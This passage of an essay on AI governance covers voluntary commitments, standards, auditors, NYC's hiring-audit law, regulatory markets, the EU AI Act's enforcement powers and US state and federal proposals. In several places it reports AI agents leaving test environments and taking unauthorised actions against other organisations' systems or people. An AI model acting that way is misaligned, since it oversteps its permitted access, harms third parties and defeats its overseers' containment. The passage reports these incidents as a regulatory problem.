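Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more followed over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

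These scores measure disclosure, so a company that has good security but prefers not to describe it may score poorly. They still matter, because outsiders can't rely on a promise if they can't check whether the company kept it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. More companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. The pledge led many companies to publish plans, but some signatories missed the deadline.

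In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge, because the company had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide what the pledge required, and the model stayed on the market throughout the dispute.

### Technical standards

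A technical standard can replace a phrase such as "robust internal controls" with a list of requirements that somebody can check. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. The company can then pay a certification firm to confirm that it meets the standard. This is close to management-based regulation, except that no law requires it.

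The certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't guarantee any particular product. The hiring vendor could hold one and still sell a tool that marks down women with career breaks, as long as it followed its own process for finding and handling risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. By September 2026 it had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Mascellino. The certificate may still have been accurate, because the standard doesn't specify how to build a test environment that a capable agent can't leave.

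European harmonised standards carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight, and private standards bodies write the details at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirement. A vendor may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the law lets the vendor assess its own compliance.

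The Commission first asked for these standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the date. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and gave the lack of standards as a reason. A government that relies on private bodies for the details of a law can't easily enforce it until those bodies finish writing them.

A more basic objection is that technical committees decide questions about people's rights. Whoever writes the bias standard for hiring software must choose what equal treatment means. The tool could select the same proportion of female applicants as male applicants, or its scores could be equally reliable for both groups, but it usually can't do both when the groups' recorded qualifications differ. Engineers can explain this conflict but have no special authority to settle it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a democratic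 deficit, because private actors make choices that elected governments should make.

The membership of the committees makes the problem worse. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of the joint European committee on AI standards and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, and they can afford to send people to years of meetings, while trade unions and applicants' groups usually can't.

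Under EU law, the Commission can reject a standard, and the AI Act allows it to write its own specifications if private standards neglect fundamental rights. But its officials may lack the expertise to use these powers well. It would be safer for legislators to decide how large a gap in selection rates a vendor must justify, and for the standards committee to decide how to measure it.

### Auditors and who pays them

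The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal developed a general theory of third parties such as auditors in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017). Earlier theories mostly considered a regulator and its target. Their theory adds the regulatory intermediary, which stands between the two and helps the regulator influence the target. In the hiring case, the regulator might be a city, the intermediary an auditing firm and the target the employer. A non-profit certifier, or a private body that makes its own rules, can also fill one of these roles.

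A regulator turns to an intermediary for things it lacks, such as technical expertise, enough inspectors, independence or public trust, and gives up some control in return. The intermediary has its own interests, including keeping its clients, and it interprets the rules as it applies them. Capture also becomes more complicated, because a vendor can capture the auditor without capturing the regulator, or auditors can persuade the regulator to require a service that mainly benefits auditors.

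An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much an audit depends on who pays for it. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, involving 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

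Under the ordinary system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors achieved on its own. It is still unusually strong evidence, because it assigned plants to the two systems at random.

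Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, much as the Gujarat factories did under the system that failed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. An auditor might judge controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave both questions open. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that careful auditors need rules to protect them from cheaper, less careful competitors.

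AI is also harder to audit than chimney emissions. An inspector can repeat a pollution reading with a second meter, but two competent evaluators may test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions. Paying auditors centrally would remove one reason for them to be lenient, but they would still need to know what to test.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

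In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as job applicants would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole basis for the decision, carries more weight than any other criterion or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at a ranking before choosing can decide that its tool is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has exempted itself or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The study also can't show how many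 of the 391 employers used automated tools.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. American employment agencies traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly every ratio in the published audits was above that level. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, since a company with an embarrassing result could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply.

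Even an honest auditor can miss a fault. Suppose the hiring tool selects 30 per cent of men, 30 per cent of women without a career break and only 10 per cent of women with one. If a fifth of the women have had a break, the rate for all women is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10, or 26 per cent. The impact ratio is 26 ÷ 30, about 0.87, so the tool looks acceptable even though it selects women with breaks at a third of the rate for other applicants. An engineer or an applicants' group that knew about the problem could have told the auditor to compare those women separately.

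Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about, so a department that waits for complaints will seldom have anything to investigate.

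So few employers published an audit under Local Law 144 that the law is poor evidence against audits in general, but it is much better evidence against letting firms decide whether an audit rule applies to them. A city could require every large employer to declare which tools it uses, including any it believes are exempt, so that inspectors have a list to check.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose giving governments more control over the intermediaries. Their regulatory market develops the proposal in their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released as a preprint in December 2019. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough and that industry standards leave public questions to private bodies, and they intend the market to solve both problems together.

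The proposal works in steps.

1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as no unjustifiable difference in how a hiring tool treats protected groups.
2. Private companies develop ways to achieve that result and apply for a licence as regulators. To get one, they have to show the government that their methods work.
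3. The law requires the firms that make or use the AI to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose between regulators but can't do without one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises breaches. It might, for example, build software that continually samples a bank's automated decisions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the result it chose at the start.

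Regulated firms pay their private regulators, as they pay auditors, so they might all choose the most lenient one. The licence is supposed to prevent this. Private regulators can compete on price, speed or better testing methods, but one whose clients fail to achieve the required result risks losing its business.

Suppose a private regulator has 50 clients that each pay €100,000 a year, so it earns €5 million. By relaxing its bias tests, it could attract ten more clients and earn €6 million. If the government discovered this, it would revoke the licence and the regulator would lose the whole year's income. Relaxing the tests would therefore raise the regulator's expected income for the year only if the chance of discovery were below one in six. The threat would be stronger if the regulator also stood to lose later years' income.

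The government still needs enough expertise to notice when a private regulator gets poor results, although measuring outcomes at a few regulators is easier than writing rules for thousands of firms. It also has to be willing to revoke a regulator's licence, which is difficult if only two or three exist and much of the industry depends on each. Financial auditing already has this problem. Only four large international accounting firms remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, so governments have had a reason to avoid destroying another.

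The proposal suits harms that happen often enough to count. A government can sample hiring decisions and compare private regulators within a year. It can't compare them by the number of catastrophes their clients cause, because even a careless regulator's clients could go for years without causing one. For those risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires the expertise whose shortage the market was meant to solve.

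Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case. They also see an international advantage, because one private regulator could obtain licences in many countries and adapt its service to each government's requirements. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be regulated under the proposal and might prefer it to a single public agency. However, the proposal isn't especially lenient, because unlike the White House accord, it would oblige Anthropic to accept a regulator that the government could put out of business.

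### Ethics-washing and symbolic compliance

Critics call a company's promises "ethics-washing" when they improve its image or delay legislation without changing what the company does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 after serving on the EU's expert group on AI. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the final guidelines called them "critical concerns". The charge is hard to prove in a particular case because it concerns motives, and a company that fails to fund a policy may still have adopted it sincerely.

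In the sociologist Lauren Edelman's account, companies can comply symbolically without acting in bad faith. She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but didn't say exactly what an employer had to do. Companies responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these measures from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to comply. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked, so the regulated companies helped decide what the law meant.

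In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) tested the last step using 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time.

AI law could easily repeat this process. "Fair" and "safe" are at least as vague as "discrimination", and selling certificates is already a large business. A court might accept the hiring vendor's audit, with its ratio of 0.87, as proof that the woman with the career break had no case. The European presumption of conformity writes some of this deference into the law from the start.

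Formal structures sometimes work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training did little to increase the number of women and black people in management, but making a specific person or committee responsible for progress did more. This supports the part of the White House accord that makes a board committee responsible for ensuring the company fixes problems, provided the committee meets and sees honest reports.

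The other danger is capture by large companies, especially of the planned standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, eNCA reports. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Cohere and these competitors all have a commercial interest in the matter. A test that costs $10 million to pass would be a small expense for Google but could shut out a start-up whose model is no more dangerous.

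### A public sanction in the background

Supporters of self-regulation reply that it can work when a public authority is ready to punish failure. The American chemical industry and the nuclear industry are a useful comparison.

After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. In its early years, the code had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation without changing their practices.

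American nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its experts inspect and grade every plant, and chief executives see how their grades compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the inspectorate largely a success and credited this partly to the power of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the industry's inspectors criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and within about a year the company's leaders had left. The companies also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so they had a strong reason to watch one another.

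Finance shows that the public authority has to watch the self-regulator too. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them but hadn't stopped the practice. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured the association and made it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

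AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motives, since one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all. But their American pledges have no equivalent of the Commission behind them. The White House accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, which makes the threat of it less credible. A short statute could provide such a regulator and leave most of the accord as it is. It could let a public agency choose each company's auditor and pay the auditor from a common fund, as in Gujarat, and halt a model's release if the company refuses to fix what the auditor finds.

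## What only the state can do

The state can bind a company that disagrees, a power that companies can't give each other. For example, a state agency could be empowered to choose a company's auditor and halt its releases. At least five jobs in AI governance depend on this power: forcing companies to disclose information, imposing duties on all of them, stopping dangerous activities, making those responsible compensate their victims, and settling conflicts between values on the public's behalf.

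### Why voluntary bodies can't do these jobs

A public authority can demand test results from the vendor of a hiring system and fine it for refusing. A voluntary body can make disclosure a condition of membership, but a company with something to hide can leave or never join.

A legal duty also binds a company's competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can raise standards without a legal duty. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This may well spread practices that recruits notice and like. It's much less likely to spread one that shortens a company's lead by months, and Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is also very real.

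An industry body can expel a member that does something dangerous, but cannot make it stop. Some private companies can stop others. For example, a cloud provider could cut off a developer's access to its computers. But the provider might compete with that developer, and unless its contract says otherwise, it need not give reasons or hear an appeal, whereas a regulator normally has to do both.

Compensation needs law because people harmed by AI often have no contract with the company that built it. An industry could set up a fund, but its members would decide who qualifies, and companies outside the scheme would pay nothing. The law also has gaps. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order its maker to hand over evidence. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination,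 so the woman the tool marked down for her career break would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's ban on "nudification" software required legislators to settle a conflict between values. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators had to weigh the protection of those people against freedom of expression and freedom to do business. The ban does not cover cartoonish images. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the ban only if realistic non-consensual intimate images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

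A committee of engineers could have written similar definitions, but the makers of nudification apps would have ignored them, and people who disagreed with them couldn't have voted the committee out. A democratic mandate makes a decision more legitimate, but elected legislators still make bad choices and neglect minorities.

### Duties at several scales in the EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows that the AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Hiring software counts as high-risk, so its provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, will have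 to follow the instructions, monitor the software and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act therefore reaches the recruiter through her employer. If she has one afternoon to read 400 applications and no authority to depart from the ranking, the employer will be in breach. She won't be fined herself, which fits the evidence that practitioners need authority and support more than personal duties.

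Legislators have weakened a broader duty on staff competence to spare small businesses. The original Act required providers and deployers of every kind of AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. An inspector will find it hard to prove that a company has broken the new rule if it bought a short online course.

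Another amendment should help engineers check for bias. Data protection law specially protects information about ethnicity, health and religion, so a vendor may be afraid to collect it even for this purpose. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when nothing else would work, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This avoids the mistake of the imaginary legislature that banned a sensitive input.

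The July amendments also changed the timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
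| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The hiring vendor may gain more than 16 months from the delay. If it lawfully sells one copy of its tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it changes that design significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding products already in use. But it also gives the vendor a reason to avoid changing an old design, even to fix the career-break problem, because a repair big enough to do that might count as a significant change.

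Which authority enforces the rules depends partly on whether the company selling a tool also built the underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it. If a small vendor built a similar tool on the same model, a national authority would supervise the vendor. Several countries were late in setting up their authorities, and legislators gave this as one reason for the delay.

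### A code companies can refuse to sign

Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts sets out how to meet them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. The code is a suggested method of compliance, so Meta still has the same legal duties without signing it, which is the main difference between this code and the White House accord.

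The code has limited legal force. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code doesn't create a presumption that a company has met the law. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that companies have an incentive to sign because the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in more detail.

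This is a sensible use of the enforcement pyramid as long as officials keep checking the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The companies may have signed sincerely, but their signatures gave officials little evidence of how well they could contain an agent under test.

### The Commission's new powers

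Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over makers of general-purpose models, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, possibly with access to the source code. It can then require the company to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

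Before using its later powers, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company voluntarily offers a suitable remedy for a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

The July amendments added detailed powers for the AI Office over the AI systems it supervises. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty on it of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million, and the maximum fine for a breach would be €300 million.

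However, the inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and the largest developers do much of their work in California. The office can order a company to give it remote access to a system, but it can't arrive unannounced at a laboratory there while engineers are testing an agent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of the most capable models received extra questions about serious risks. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels may help make up for how little each company can see of its supply chain, because an employer's software supplier can now tell the office about a fault that the model's maker won't discuss.

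*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it hadn't announced a fine or a recall under the new powers. Four months is too short to call this a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously as soon as they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. But AI developers may release several new models in two years, so a fine over one model could arrive after the developer has replaced it.

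### A small staff with a large job

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) give similar figures for the people who will use the new powers. The Commission wants 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

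Nobody knows exactly how many people the work needs. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. If there were ten such companies, the office could assign almost four of its 38 safety staff to each. That might be enough to read a company's risk assessments and question its engineers, but probably not enough to repeat many of its tests.

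The amended Act requires that the office have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. The office can hire outside experts and charge a company for the cost of investigating its breaches. These provisions help, though Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

Officials also need political support. Soares reports that after the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a different digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a high price. More engineers wouldn't protect the AI Office from a trade threat, which might deter the Commission from imposing a justified fine.

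### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. In each, they looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting incidents.

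Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions applied to uses of AI nearly four times as often as to a system's capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

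These figures come from a working paper and count minor and major provisions equally, but they still show how rarely governments combine knowledge with authority. A public evaluator that finds a dangerous ability but can only publish its findings depends on the developer's goodwill, much as a voluntary body does.

Schwab and colleagues also describe a dispute about how much European rules can help people elsewhere. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used the new version worldwide. Christoph has argued that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers. Other researchers reply that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both sides may be right about different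 rules, because a developer can prepare a summary of training data for Europe alone, while a safeguard trained into a model will usually be present everywhere the model is sold.

### The United States: state laws and federal pledges

American companies build many of the most advanced models, but the binding duties on their developers come mainly from state laws. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. It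 also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Neither law requires a regulator's approval before release, and the penalties are small for the largest companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. A threshold based on computing operations is easy to check, but it misses models that reach the same ability with less computing.

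Schwab and colleagues cite research that found other gaps in SB 53. The law doesn't require developers to report near misses, and it has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. So a developer might never have to report that ten agents had tried and failed to leave their test environments, although the pattern would be a useful warning.

The federal government has relied on voluntary pledges such as the White House accord. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, proposals and guidance, with a survey of 272 experts. Finance and healthcare received relatively little attention in the documents, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. Most documents that mentioned a particular risk or sector gave it no more than a few sentences.

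Hung and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the sectors are poorly regulated. The collection leaves out general laws, such as the lending law that a bank must still obey when it uses AI to refuse loans. But few of the documents contain detailed procedures, which supports the view that federal policy has been stronger on aims than on enforceable rules.

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. It backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, enforced by the threat of withholding federal money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

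Overriding state AI laws before Congress has passed anything comparable would remove existing duties and leave voluntary pledges in their place. There is still a good argument for a single national law, since a model is the same in California and Ohio, and a small vendor may struggle to follow dozens of different rules. But federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although Trump could veto a bill.

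### What state policymakers overlook

State legislators often lack technical staff, so many states have set up committees to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in different sectors, then compared the risks with a catalogue drawn from academic research.

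The reports called for balance but consistently emphasised benefits more than risks, which they usually discussed briefly and one at a time. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and how computers affect them, pay more attention to how a risk depends on the people and organisations around the software. A committee might list "biased output" as a risk of hiring software, while these researchers would also ask how hurried recruiters use the ranking and whether a rejected applicant can challenge it.

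A law based on the narrower description might require only a test of the model, which the vendor could pass even if the employer then used the tool badly. However, the study compares reports, not the laws that followed them, and academics who specialise in technology's harms may tend to emphasise risks. Migineishvili and colleagues say that neither group's view is ideal. They also cite research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, although states that already wanted such laws may have been more likely to set up a committee.

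Public authority doesn't guarantee that a government understands the problem. Legislators could partly correct this at little expense by giving practitioners, employers and affected people seats on the committees.

### Amodei's proposed legislation

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its five parts would be compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release.

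The speed limit is meant to prevent models from building better models so quickly that people lose track of what is happening. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 120 days and immediately puts it to work on the next. If work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could carry on with the older model.

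The gap between 14 days and 90 reflects the laboratories' prisoner's dilemma. A law could ease that dilemma by making every American developer wait, but a foreign competitor might not wait. Amodei opposes a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A long compulsory delay raises the same worry to a lesser degree.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. That is only partly true of the industry, since *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the same day.

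Other critics want regulation but question the industry's role in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also considers regulation necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

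These critics are right about who should write the law. A company can propose a useful rule and still choose a threshold that suits it, so legislators should take evidence from smaller developers and affected groups before setting the threshold. The speed limit would restrict the leading company more than those behind it, which makes the charge of capture less convincing there. The charge is more convincing against compulsory audits and resident evaluators, because a large company can afford them more easily. A law could reduce that problem by exempting less capable models and charging small developers lower fees.

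### Is the state too slow and too ignorant?

The usual objection to relying on governments is that they move too slowly to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI, by contrast, went in four years from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

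The delayed European rules support the comparison, but governments aren't always slow. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. By July, legislators had added a ban on such systems to the AI Act, and it applied from 2 December. They probably acted this quickly because the harm was obvious and few people defended it. Rules for high-risk AI are harder because they depend on technical standards that take years to write.

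Some delays come from a lack of staff. American drug companies complained for years about slow reviews at the Food and Drug Administration, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge them fees and hire more reviewers. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the typical approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the agency withdrew a slightly higher share of drugs for safety reasons, so faster reviews may miss more safety problems. An agency that depends on fees may also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. A fixed levy that companies owe whatever the regulator decides would reduce that risk.

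A government can acquire technical knowledge too. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test advanced models. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions against real systems or people 19 times in ten test runs. Despite its expertise, the institute had the same trouble as the companies in containing the agents. Public evaluators therefore need containment rules and outside checks too.

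The objection is strongest when the state tries to specify every technical detail. It applies much less to performance-based and management-based rules, because regulators can update their guidance as methods improve, without a new law.

### Does relying on others excuse a weak state?

Some critics worry that governments will rely on companies, auditors and standards bodies to avoid paying for their own expertise. Dispersed regulation can make this cost-saving look like a principled choice about how to govern.

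The case that some parts of AI governance need the state is fairly strong. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because private committees hadn't finished the standards, and legislators had no alternative ready. Elsewhere, governments have created evaluators without giving them powers. The US federal government has asked companies to hire their own auditors and has announced no way to check the results.

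Even a well-funded regulator can reasonably rely on others for some of its work. No agency can watch every recruiter, and employing a state specialist in every use of AI makes little sense. Relying on outside help becomes an excuse when the agency can no longer judge whether that help is any good.

To keep that ability, an AI regulator could copy the Gujarat trial and repeat a random sample of the tests that auditors or companies submit. It would need its own engineers, enough computing power and legal access to the models. It could then leave most testing to others and still find out when a certificate was wrong.

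## Many regulators or one strong regulator

Defenders of a single authority see little reason to divide the work among auditors, standards committees and a dozen other agencies once a legislature has funded a regulator that can repeat auditors' tests.

### The case for one authority

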